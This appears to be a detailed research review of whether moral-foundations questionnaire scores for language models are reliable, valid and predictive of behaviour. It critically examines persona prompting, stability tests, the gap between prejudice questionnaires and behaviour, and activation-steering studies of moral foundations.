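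The shifts are so large partly because both conditions are extreme. Few people, liberal or conservative, would deny that cruelty matters to right and wrong, so almost no one would reject every care item as the persona does. Most models already score high on care without a persona, so telling them to endorse it may change little, and much of the 5.76-point shift could come from telling them to reject it. Comparing each condition with the model's unprompted scores would show how much.

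The two questionnaires also overlap. The MFQ-30 has an item on whether all children need to learn respect for authority, and the Political Compass has one on whether discipline is the most important thing for children to learn. Another MFQ-30 item, on the unfairness of inherited wealth, is close to an economic policy question. A model that stays consistent with the answers in its prompt will therefore shift its Political Compass score even if it has learned nothing about how people's moral and political views are related.

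Yuan and colleagues collected human answers only for two broader ethical theories, utilitarianism and deontology (roughly, judging acts by their consequences and judging them by duties). They recruited 100 British and American participants and, for each theory, compared 30 who mostly endorsed it with 30 who mostly rejected it. Participants who endorsed utilitarianism were 0.8 points further right economically and 1.9 points more authoritarian than those who rejected it. The models shifted by 2.4 and 2.0 points, so their economic shift was three times the human difference, while their social shift was about the same. Some excess is expected, because participants counted as endorsing utilitarianism if most of their answers were utilitarian, whereas the models' prompts endorsed it on every item. There is no such human comparison for the five moral foundations, so the table shows what models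 associate with each foundation but not whether the associations have the right strength.

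## Do the scores predict how a model judges cases and behaves?

Differences between models' MFQ-30 scores have so far poorly predicted differences in their behavior. In a comparison of 16 models, the scores had weak or negative correlations with the advice the models gave on everyday dilemmas. The scores may still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as comparing two versions of one model, but that use needs separate evidence.

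### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives about the same result when nothing relevant has changed. For instance, a model's purity score should barely change if the item "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" is reworded as "Maintaining sexual purity is an essential and precious virtue". A test is valid if it measures what its designers intended.

Questionnaire scores have convergent validity when they agree with another measure of the same thing, or of something that theory connects to it. A model with a high purity score on the MFQ-30, for example, should judge purity violations in the vignettes more harshly than other models do. Ecological validity requires the scores to agree with behaviour in ordinary use. If a user asks whether to go over her manager's head, a model with a high authority score should be more likely to advise against it.

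A test can be reliable without being valid. A model that answered 4 to every item would get the same scores every time, and they would predict nothing. But an unreliable test can't predict much, because random error in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures, each between 0 and 1. If the reliability is 0.6 for the questionnaire and 0.8 for the measure of behaviour, even a perfect relationship will appear as a correlation of only about 0.69. Random error can make a positive relationship harder to detect, but it will make the observed correlation negative only by chance.

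### Abstract principles and concrete cases

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) was an early test of convergent validity, in which Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave models both the MFQ-30 and the vignettes. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not produce valid results, which left GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now long out of date. The researchers tested how well each model's questionnaire scores predicted its vignette ratings, and compared the result with human studies. Both models were fairly consistent within each instrument, but the abstract values they expressed in the questionnaire conflicted with their judgments of concrete cases in the vignettes, which the researchers called hypocrisy.

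Other researchers summarize the result in nearly opposite ways. Kirgis describes it as significant inconsistency between the two surveys. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, describe it as reasonable validity but low reliability.

Part of the difficulty is that a correlation means something different for a single model than it does among people. Among people, the questionnaire can predict vignette ratings because someone who cares more about purity than others do shows it on both instruments. Two models are too few for such a comparison, so the variation has to come from repeated answers by the same model. If a model's care score drops from 4.5 in one run to 4.3 in the next only because of random token sampling, there is no reason for its vignette ratings to drop too. The correlation will be near zero, however coherent the model's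 values are.

Nunes and colleagues also discuss the "correct answer effect", in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time, as if the question had one right answer. With even less variation in the answers, a correlation is harder to detect.

Comparing models' average scores with people's avoids this problem. The two instruments do seem to disagree on that comparison, since models scored well below people on loyalty in Kirgis's vignette ratings but not on the MFQ-30 in Costa and colleagues' study. Hypocrisy is a strong word for this gap, because a person can sincerely value loyalty and still see little harm in an employee's joke about his company.

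Kirgis also compared the models' vignette ratings with their written justifications. He measured how strongly the words in each justification were associated with each foundation, using lists of virtue and vice words such as "loyalty" and "betrayal". Models from xAI used less care and fairness language than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and these differences in wording resembled the differences in the models' ratings. But he invited the model to explain its rating on the next line of the same response. A model that has just rated an act "extremely wrong" will naturally write a justification that fits the rating, so these justifications are not independent evidence of how it would discuss the same act with a user.

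### How stable are the answers?

Jung and colleagues ran a broader test, published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. The first version, released in October 2025, covered 13 models, and they later extended it to 17. They used the MFQ-30 and two questionnaires on prejudice. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory separates hostile sexism from a benevolent kind that idealizes women as pure and in need of protection, and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale measures attitudes towards Black Americans.

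The models were two versions of Gemini 2.5, 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments. Each item was given in a separate prompt and run five times at the model's default temperature, with a different random seed each time.

The researchers made three changes and counted how many answers stayed exactly the same. They reworded the items, reversed the order of the options, and ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". The table gives the share of unchanged MFQ-30 answers for six of the 17 models, along with averages calculated from the published figures for all 17.

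| | Reworded items | Reversed options | Changed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Average of 17 models | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

Jung and colleagues call the overall reliability of the three tests moderate. The result for reversed options is the most worrying, because the order of a list should not affect a moral opinion. On average, more than two in five answers changed, even though this test was easier than Andersen and Dichas's reversed scale, which changed the meaning of each digit. Here each number kept its label and only the order of the list changed, so a model that always chose 4 would have passed.

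Some of the changes in answers after rewording are reasonable. "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became "For a good society, justice is essential", which is a weaker claim and easier to accept. In another item, someone who did something disgusting became someone who "behaved in a vile way", which already implies a moral fault. The researchers therefore also gave both versions to people and used the consistency of the 144 who passed the attention checks as the standard for the models.

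The count of unchanged answers has its own weaknesses. A change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 0 to 5, and small changes count even when they go in opposite directions and cancel out in a foundation's average. Sampling noise also affects the count. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a third of its answers when only a punctuation mark changed, and hardly more when the items were reworded. Repeating the identical prompt would show how many of its answers change through sampling alone.

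Answers that stay the same after a trivial change to the prompt can also be misleading. On the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers when the punctuation changed but none when the options were reversed. It apparently chose options by their position in the list, regardless of their meaning.

### Agreement with other questionnaires

To test convergent validity, Jung and colleagues checked three relationships known from human studies. Across models, they expected racism scores to correlate positively with sexism scores, authority scores positively with benevolent sexism scores, and fairness scores negatively with hostile sexism scores. All three correlations had the expected sign, with magnitudes between 0.37 and 0.47. With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so none of the three is strong evidence alone, but together their expected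 signs give some support for convergent validity.

These correlations may also come partly from overlap between the questionnaires. One of the six authority items on the MFQ-30 states that men and women have different roles to play in society. A model whose answers reject traditional views of women will score lower on benevolent sexism and, because of that item, on authority too, regardless of its answers about obeying a manager. Recalculating the correlations without the item would show how much it contributes to them.

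A model trained to avoid offensive statements will tend to reject racist and sexist ones and to endorse fairness. If some models have had more of this training than others, scores on different questionnaires will correlate as expected, even if the training has had little effect on how the models behave elsewhere.

### Agreement with advice

Jung and colleagues tested ecological validity by asking the models for advice on realistic moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager. They took the dilemmas on care, fairness and loyalty from the DailyDilemmas collection, and those on authority and purity from Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma came with a possible action that would uphold or violate one foundation. GPT-4o classified the models' advice as favouring the action, opposing it or ambiguous. Its classifications matched the researchers' own in 88 of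 100 cases.

A model's advice score on a foundation is the share of dilemmas in which its advice upheld that foundation. Centaur did not follow the instructions well enough to be scored, although its MFQ-30 answers had been the most stable under rewording. The table summarizes the results for the other 16 models.

| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Fairness | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
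| Loyalty | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Authority | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Purity | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Jung and colleagues tested the ecological validity of the MFQ-30 by checking whether models with higher authority scores gave more advice that upheld authority, and likewise for the other foundations. They found only negative or weak positive correlations, and they conclude that the questionnaire scores do not reflect how models behave.

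The average advice scores give the questionnaire more support than the correlations do. Models upheld fairness and care more often than loyalty and authority, which matches the usual order of their MFQ-30 scores. Purity is an exception, since most models score lowest on it in the questionnaire but it was not the foundation they upheld least often. However, the order in the advice scores may reflect differences between the dilemmas written for each foundation. Those on authority, for example, may describe more unreasonable bosses and parents. The correlations avoid this problem because they compare models on the same dilemmas.

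Sixteen models are a small sample, and several are different sizes of the same model. If the true correlations were around 0.6, correlations this weak on every foundation would be very unlikely, but true correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily produce them. The models also gave similar advice. Fourteen of the 16 purity scores lie between 0.49 and 0.57, so the correlation depends on a ranking decided by small differences. Random variation between runs is a lesser problem. Judging by the published standard deviations, it accounts for roughly 10 to 25 percent of the variance in the averaged advice scores, too little to hide a strong relationship.

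The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret. Ambiguous advice does not count as upholding a foundation, so a model that sets out both sides and leaves the choice to the user gets low scores on all five. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had the lowest advice scores on care, authority and purity and was within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It may well have given vague advice rather than opposing all five foundations. Counting only clear recommendations would distinguish vague advice from opposition.

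A dilemma also usually involves more than one concern. Someone deciding whether to defy an order that would hurt a colleague must weigh authority against care. A model that scores 3 on authority and 5 on care should advise defiance, and so should a model that scores 2 and 4. The difference between the two scores may therefore predict advice better than either score alone, but Jung and colleagues tested each foundation separately.

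Their human participants took the questionnaires but did not advise on the dilemmas, so the study has no human correlation between scores and advice to compare with the models' results. People's moral scores might not predict this kind of advice well either. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model judgments on 1,618 real-life dilemmas. A collection of that size would suit a larger test if the people who judged the dilemmas also took the MFQ-30.

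Advising a user to report a colleague is different from reporting the colleague. This difference matters more when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks through email or other software, because it might find evidence of misconduct and have to decide what to do. A test could present the same conflict once as a request for advice and once as a situation the model must decide how to handle itself, then check whether the questionnaire scores predict both the advice and the action.

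### Racism and sexism scores

The gap between scores and behaviour was wider on the two prejudice tests. Jung and colleagues measured racial bias by having models recommend neighbourhoods in large American cities to white and Black users whose profiles were otherwise identical. They measured sexism by counting gender-stereotyped words in reference letters for men and women. In both cases the correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were moderately to strongly negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse.

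Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions activate guardrails, the caution that developers train into models. A statement such as "Women are too easily offended" is an obvious test for sexism, while a request for a reference letter is not.

Differences in capability may also help explain the negative correlation between racism questionnaire scores and unequal neighbourhood recommendations. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the questionnaire but recommend neighbourhoods more unequally. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the measure of unequal recommendations rose from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.21 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.01, almost perfectly equal, but a model that small may have learned too little about these cities to discriminate. Larger models have learned more about which neighbourhoods are wealthy and who lives in them,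 which would make their recommendations more unequal. They have also learned more about which survey answers sound acceptable, which would lower their questionnaire scores.

### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing in a model?

We would expect these results if the MFQ-30 measured one thing in people and something else in models. Psychologists validated it on people, who differ in upbringing, temperament and religion. That evidence doesn't automatically apply to a language model, even one whose answers look human. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cautions that results on moral tests need not reflect stable moral beliefs. It cites work on the Defining Issues Test, which measures how sophisticated a person's moral reasoning is, where models did substantially worse when the language or the prompt changed.

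Models were probably trained on the questionnaire, which is one reason to doubt that their scores predict how they judge cases or behave. Its items have been online since 2008, along with scoring instructions and many papers on how liberals and conservatives answer. A model might recognize the questionnaire and answer as the published literature describes a typical respondent, even though the MFQ-30, unlike a mathematics test, has no correct answers to memorize.

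The reworded items rule out word-for-word memory, since their wording was new and could not have been in the training data. But a model could still recognize them, because the prompts kept the original instructions and answer options, and "Whether or not someone was brutal" is easy to identify as a version of the MFQ-30 item on cruelty. A stronger check would use new questions about the same concerns in an unfamiliar format and compare the average scores. The share of unchanged answers is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the answers moved in a consistent direction.

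People also give socially desirable answers, and psychologists reduce this by making surveys anonymous. Anonymity doesn't help with a model, because its developers rewarded acceptable answers during training and the resulting habits don't depend on who sees the answers. The problem is probably worst for care and fairness, where the admirable answer is obvious. A score of 4.8 on care may show that a model has learned what a decent person would say, but it doesn't show how the model will weigh suffering against a user's instructions.

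Low variation between models also makes prediction harder. If nearly every model scores between 4 and 5 on care, the remaining differences may come more from one odd item or a preference for certain digits than from moral concern. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Abdurahman and colleagues for the related finding that models' moral answers vary little and are only weakly linked to the other traits that moral foundations should correlate with.

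The division into five foundations, which rests on factor analysis of human answers, may not carry over to language models either. Jung and colleagues report that two teams ran similar analyses on language models' answers to personality tests and found arbitrary factors that did not match the human ones. One of these studies is *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025). For moral foundations, Kirgis's vignette data only partly matched the expected grouping.

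Factor analysis needs a sample of individuals, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as an individual for language models. Jung and colleagues left the method out for this reason. Repeated answers from one model differ only by chance. Personas give more variation, but if a model plays a priest and a punk musician, the correlations between their scores show what the model has learned about such people and little about the model itself. Using many different models is closer to the human case. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a personality inventory to 244 models from 49 families, and the MFQ-2 could be tested in the same way. But models within a family share much of their training, so 244 models provide less information than 244 unrelated people.

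### Comparing versions of one model

A defender of the questionnaire can accept all this and still argue that it helps developers check whether an update has changed a model. For that purpose, the score only has to respond to some kinds of change, and developers don't need to believe that the model has a human-like sense of purity.

The negative results on advice do not refute this more modest claim, because they come from comparisons between different models. In the invented example below, three models answer the authority items and give advice, both before and after an update.

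| | Authority score before | Authority score after | Advice upholding authority before | Advice upholding authority after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 2.6 | 34% | 40% |
| Model B | 2.6 | 3.2 | 28% | 34% |
| Model C | 3.2 | 3.8 | 22% | 28% |

At both times, the model with the highest authority score gives the least deferential advice, and the correlation between models is perfectly negative. Within each model, however, the authority score and the deference of its advice rise together over time. This could happen if, for example, the models differ in how readily they agree with statements, while an update affects all three in the same way.

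The defence depends on whether real models behave like this, which has to be tested by experiment. Researchers would have to make many versions of one model, measure each version's questionnaire scores and advice, and check whether the two change together. The racism results are a reason not to assume they will, because comparisons within a model family also pointed in the wrong direction, although models of different sizes differ in much more than a typical update would change. Abdulhai and colleagues' donation task compares one model under different prompts, but the prompts could have affected the donations directly. Some steering experiments check whether a shift on one questionnaire carries over to a second. These test part of the same claim, but not the link with behaviour.

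The comparison also requires everything else to stay the same, including the wording, the order of the options, the temperature and the treatment of refusals. This is difficult because an update can change how a model takes the test. If a new version refuses fewer items, chooses higher digits more often or follows the scale more accurately, its scores will shift without any change in its moral judgments. Giving both versions attention checks and a reversed scale would catch many such cases. Items on unrelated subjects would too, since a version that has only become more agreeable should also rate those higher.

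Anyone who relies on this defence can't also use the scores to compare models with people. If the score only indicates change, a model's purity score of 1.4 does not show that it cares less about purity than the average American, who scores 2.1. That comparison assumes that the same rating means the same thing for both, and the defence was meant to avoid that assumption.

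## Do the scores move when a moral foundation is steered inside the model?

Adding a direction for a moral foundation to a model's activations moves its questionnaire score. The shifts range from a few hundredths of a point to about half a point on the 1 to 5 scale of the MFQ-2, much less than a persona prompt can produce. The best evidence comes from *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, in which Yu, Yi and colleagues steered 14 open models towards and away from each of five foundations. It is less clear that their directions act specifically on moral concerns, because the researchers do not report how far a random direction would move the same scores or how steering one foundation affected the others.

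### From vignettes to a direction

Yu and colleagues built their directions from the Moral Foundations Vignettes. They had GPT-5 mini write similar scenarios, such as one about a teenager who laughs as a stranger fumbles with groceries, until each foundation had more than 200. They also collected 216 scenarios about people who break a social norm without doing anything immoral. Experts reviewed the new scenarios, and 39 people rated how wrong the behavior was in a sample of old and new ones. The averages were 3.45 and 3.31 out of 5, which the researchers accepted as practically equivalent.

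Each model then read every scenario, and the team recorded its activations at the last token. To get the care direction at a given layer, they averaged the activations for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for the social norm scenarios:

$$v_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j, \qquad v = \frac{v_{\text{raw}}}{\lVert v_{\text{raw}} \rVert}$$

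Here *A* is the set of care scenarios, *B* is the set of social norm scenarios, and *h* is the activation vector for one scenario. Dividing by the length gives a unit vector, which has a length of 1. The team repeated this for every foundation at every layer.

Averaging over many scenarios cancels out details unrelated to morality. Andersen and Dichas, who also steered models on the Norwegian MFQ-30, computed each direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Their directions therefore include everything that distinguishes the two prompts, such as length and vocabulary.

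All of the vignettes describe violations, so the care direction is the difference between reading about cruelty and reading about odd manners. It may represent the topic of suffering more than a commitment to preventing it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that steering along such a vector changes how "Care-coded" the answers are but does not test whether the model favours individualizing values over binding ones.

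They also checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. If a direction represents loyalty, posts about loyalty should lie further along it than comparison posts without moral content. They did, but only slightly. At the layer with the best separation, a randomly chosen loyalty post scored higher than a randomly chosen comparison post about 56 percent of the time in the median base model (one without post-training), against 50 percent by chance. Authority had the clearest separation of any foundation, at 61 percent.

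### Adding the direction and scoring the answers

To steer a model, the team gave it an MFQ-2 item and added a multiple of the unit vector to its activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

They did this only at the last position of the prompt, just before the model produces its rating. A positive α pushes the model towards the foundation and a negative α pushes it away.

The same α can be a large disturbance in one model and a negligible one in another, because typical activations differ greatly in length between models. The researchers therefore divided α by the average length of the activations at that layer, which they measured on 10,000 web documents. The result is the steering ratio:

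$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{\bar r}$$

If activations at a layer have an average length of 10, a ratio of 0.20 means adding a vector of length 2. If that vector is at right angles to an activation of average length, adding it turns the activation by about 11 degrees.

The team calculated the expected rating for each item from the probabilities the model assigned to the digits 1 to 5, without having it write an answer, and then averaged the items of each foundation. They combined equality and proportionality into a single fairness score, although separating the two was the main change the MFQ-2 made to the older questionnaire. A rise in that score could come from equality alone, or from a large rise in one of the two and a small fall in the other.

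They repeated the measurement at seven steering ratios between −0.20 and 0.20 and fitted a straight line to the change in score:

$$\Delta S = k\,\rho$$

The slope *k* is the number of points the score would gain if the ratio rose by 1. No one steered that hard, so the actual shift is the slope multiplied by the ratio used.

### How far the scores move

The team steered 14 models on five foundations, which makes 70 pairs of model and foundation. In 68 of them, at the best layer, the score rose steadily as the ratio rose, and a straight line explained at least 90 percent of the variation. The two exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B. (An instruction-tuned model has been through post-training.)

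The paper gives a slope of 1.42 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the largest ratio, 0.20, shifts the score by about 0.28 points. Steering from one end of the range to the other moves it by about 0.57 points. For comparison, Aksoy found that changing the language of the questionnaire moved the MFQ-2 scores of a Llama 3.1 model of the same size by 1.5 to 2.1 points.

The text does not state which foundations the figure of 1.42 covers. It seems most likely to be an average over all five, since the study gives one number per model. Such an average would hide large differences, because this model's slopes vary almost sixfold across foundations. The table shows the published slopes per unit of α. The last column gives a rough estimate of each shift at a ratio of 0.20, assuming that 1.42 is the average of the five and that activations are about equally long at the layers chosen for each foundation.

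| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Points per unit of α | Estimated shift at ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 0.191 | 0.37 |
| Purity | 0.187 | 0.36 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 | 0.16 |
| Authority | 0.041 | 0.08 |

Persona prompts have nearly the opposite effect, moving care and fairness least. A ceiling effect may limit the care and fairness scores under persona prompts, but when an 8-billion-parameter model spreads its probability over several digits, its scores have more room to move in both directions. Yu and colleagues offer another explanation for the low authority slope, which is that post-training has merged respect for authority with ordinary social conventions. If so, subtracting the social norm average would remove part of what the authority direction should contain.

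### The effect of post-training

Post-training made the Qwen models less steerable but made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more steerable. In all four Qwen pairs, the base model was two to four times as steerable as the instruction-tuned version. The slope rose from 0.41 in the base model to 1.42 in the instruction-tuned one for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.13 to 2.62 for Mistral-7B. In the Reddit test, post-training similarly made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B but made care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers conclude that post-training rearranges moral distinctions that the model learned in pre-training.

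But a slope also depends on how widely a model spreads its probability across the ratings. Suppose steering raises the logit of each digit by 0.25 relative to the digit below it. For a shift this small, the expected rating rises by roughly the shift times the variance of the rating. A model that gives the digits 1 to 5 probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent has a variance of 1.2, so its expected rating rises by about 0.30. A model that puts 98 percent on the digit 3 and 1 percent on each neighbour has a variance of 0.02, so its expected rating rises by about 0.005. The first model therefore looks 60 times as steerable under the same shift.

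If post-training concentrated Qwen's probability on fewer answer digits, its slope would fall even if its representation of morality had not changed. Reporting the change in the logits as well as in the score would show how much of the difference between model families comes from this concentration.

### Steering with sparse features

A direction made by averaging can mix several ideas. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned collection. The collections in this study had about 33,000 to 131,000 features. Many features respond to a recognizable theme. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one care feature responds to descriptions of physical suffering and another to emotional distress.

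For each foundation, Yu and colleagues added together the ten features closest to its direction and scaled the sum to length 1. They steered four models with these sums, giving 20 model-foundation pairs. In 17 of the 20, the summed features moved the score more than the full direction did. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also moved the loyalty and authority scores, on which the full direction had little effect.

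The researchers take this as evidence that the features help produce the model's moral judgments, but the loyalty results complicate that interpretation. GPT-5.1 described what each feature responds to, human experts checked the descriptions, and no feature clearly represented loyalty. The researchers suggest that their sample of 50,000 web documents was too small to find one. Yet steering ten features with no established connection to loyalty raised the loyalty score, so a higher score does not show that the features behind it represent the foundation.

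Even the labeled features may not represent the foundation they were assigned to. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features that the researchers assigned to authority include one for polite, expert-style answers and one for mentions of assistants and assistant job titles, which have little to do with moral questions about authority, such as whether children should obey their parents.

### The cost in general ability

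Steering that damages a model could change its ratings simply by making it answer badly. To check, the researchers gave 11 of the models 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while steering them. Within the main range of ratios, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points, and nine of the 11 lost less than one. Beyond that range, the losses grew, reaching 5.2 points for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B at a ratio of −0.40. Steering with features at a ratio of 0.20 in either direction lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by about 3.4 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the full direction, so some of the features' stronger effect in that model may come from disrupting the model more.

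One of the reassuring results is uninformative because the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B scored only 26.45 percent without any steering. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the score had little room to fall. The base version of the same model scored 76.25 percent, so the instruction-tuned version's score surely understates its ability. It probably does not put its answer in the next token, where the researchers looked for it. They read the MFQ-2 ratings from the same position, which may be why this model was the only one to fail the test of a steady response.

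### The choice of layer

For each foundation, Yu and colleagues tried every layer of the model, kept those where the score rose in a nearly straight line, and chose the one with the steepest rise per unit of α. They then reported the slope at that layer on the same questionnaire items they had used to choose it. Selecting the steepest slope this way will, on average, give a larger slope than a fresh test would.

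The selection also weakens the evidence from the count of 68 out of 70. A smooth response looks nearly straight over a small enough range, whichever direction the model is steered in, so a good linear fit is weak evidence of moral content. A random direction is as likely to give a positive slope as a negative one, and the researchers needed a positive slope at only one layer. Suppose a random direction passes their test at a given layer one time in four. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the 32 layers of a small model might amount to 12 independent chances. The probability of passing at least once would then be 1 − 0.75¹², or 97 percent, which matches the observed 68 out of 70.

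The numbers in this example are invented, and real random directions might pass less often. They might also produce much smaller slopes, which would make the size of the study's slopes good evidence. We can't rule out either possibility because the study reports no steering with random directions. It compares the sparse features with a random baseline, but only for how closely they line up with the foundation directions. A fair control for steering would put many random directions through the same search over layers and compare the steepest slopes.

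The team also did not set any items aside. They could have chosen the layer using three of the six care items and measured the slope on the other three. The directions do not have this problem, since they come from the vignettes, not the questionnaire. Choosing one layer from a few dozen is a milder form of selection than fitting a direction to the answers would have been.

The meaning of a shift in scores also depends on which layer is steered. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the study lists layer 31, the model's last, in the MMLU test. No later layer can combine the added vector with the content of the item, so the vector changes the logits of the digits by nearly the same amount for every prompt, apart from a rescaling step. Steering there would raise the rating of "I am good at math" about as readily as the rating of a care item. Steering at an earlier layer at least allows the effect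 to differ between items.

### Spillover between the foundations

Yu and colleagues report how steering along each foundation's direction changes that foundation's score, but not how it changes the other four scores. The omission matters because the main result would look the same in both cases below, which use invented shifts.

| Shift after steering towards care | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
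|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives more weight to care | +0.28 | +0.05 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| The model gives higher ratings to everything | +0.28 | +0.27 | +0.25 | +0.29 | +0.26 |

Some spillover is likely because of how the team built the directions. All five subtract the same social norm average, so they share a component even if the foundations have nothing in common. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₀ be the averages for care, loyalty and social norms, measured from a common centre, and suppose that all three have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between the care and loyalty directions is then

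$$\frac{(a_1-a_0)\cdot(a_2-a_0)}{\lVert a_1-a_0\rVert\,\lVert a_2-a_0\rVert} = \frac{\lVert a_0\rVert^2}{2\lVert a_0\rVert^2} = 0.5$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the cosine between the care and loyalty directions is 0.5, a push of 0.20 along the care direction is also a push of 0.10 along the loyalty direction.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this effect in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Directions for six unrelated, non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammatical number, had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 when all were built with the same neutral sentences, and 0.013 when each concept had its own closely matched neutral sentences. Directions for six moral foundations, built with matched sentences, averaged 0.26. The directions for the foundations therefore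 do overlap, and a shared comparison set makes the overlap look larger.

The directions in that study came from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. Subtracting averages, as Yu and colleagues did, gave directions that were more similar to each other, even with matched sentences. At the model's first layer, their average cosine was 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes. The overlap may also come partly from emotion, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson calls this the main open question and did not test it.

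The foundations did not divide neatly into individualizing and binding groups inside the models in either study. Yu and colleagues tested 14 models. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, and purity stood apart from the rest in 12. Reblitz-Richardson found that care and purity were paired most often across layers. That study could not have shown that the two groups are absent, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible *p*-value was 0.10. Still, steering a model towards loyalty will probably move its authority score too.

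Reblitz-Richardson did compare the steered foundation with the others, in a preliminary test on the larger OLMo-2 7B. The measure was specificity, the average effect on text about the steered foundation minus the average effect on text about the others:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{others}}$$

Specificity rose from 0.08 at the weakest setting (α = 1) to 0.61 at α = 5 and 3.59 at α = 20. Removing a foundation's direction from the activations also disturbed text about that foundation more than text about the others. These results suggest that steering can be selective, but this test, too, lacked a comparison with random directions. Reblitz-Richardson also warns that the strongest settings push activations well outside their normal range.

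### Spillover to other values and to politics

A shift in moral concern should also change a model's answers to related questionnaires. Yu and colleagues tested this with a different direction, obtained by subtracting the average for authority scenarios from the average for care scenarios. They chose the layer where steering with this direction most increased the gap between the care and authority scores on the MFQ-2. Steering at that same layer, they gave the models a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, and one question on political views with answers from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

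If the direction represents moral concern, steering towards care should raise scores for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people close to oneself), and lower scores for tradition, conformity and conservatism. The table shows the slopes for six of the 14 models.

| | Universalism | Benevolence | Tradition | Conformity | Conservative politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
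| Expected direction | up | up | down | down | down |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | +0.35 | +0.37 | −0.68 | −1.21 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | +0.19 | +0.10 | −0.25 | −0.23 | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | +0.04 | +0.02 | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | +0.91 | +0.98 | −0.91 | −1.09 | −0.68 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | +0.21 | +0.16 | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
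| Mistral-7B, base | −0.06 | −0.08 | +0.11 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Models that moved as expected, of 14 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 4 |

The results on Schwartz's values are the study's best evidence that steering changes more than the choice of digits. The team subtracted each model's average rating from its scores, as is standard for this questionnaire, so a general rise in ratings could not have produced the pattern. They also chose the layer without looking at these answers.

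The effects are small, though. Even the steepest slope in the table, for conformity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, corresponds to a fall of 0.24 points at a ratio of 0.20. The researchers report that 76 percent of the 84 slopes, covering 14 models and six outcomes, had the expected sign. But two of the six outcomes are summary scores for broader groups of values, and one of those is the average of universalism and benevolence, so the slopes are far from independent. The count also includes slopes of any size, and 12 of the 64 with the expected sign are below 0.05, a shift of less than a hundredth of a point.

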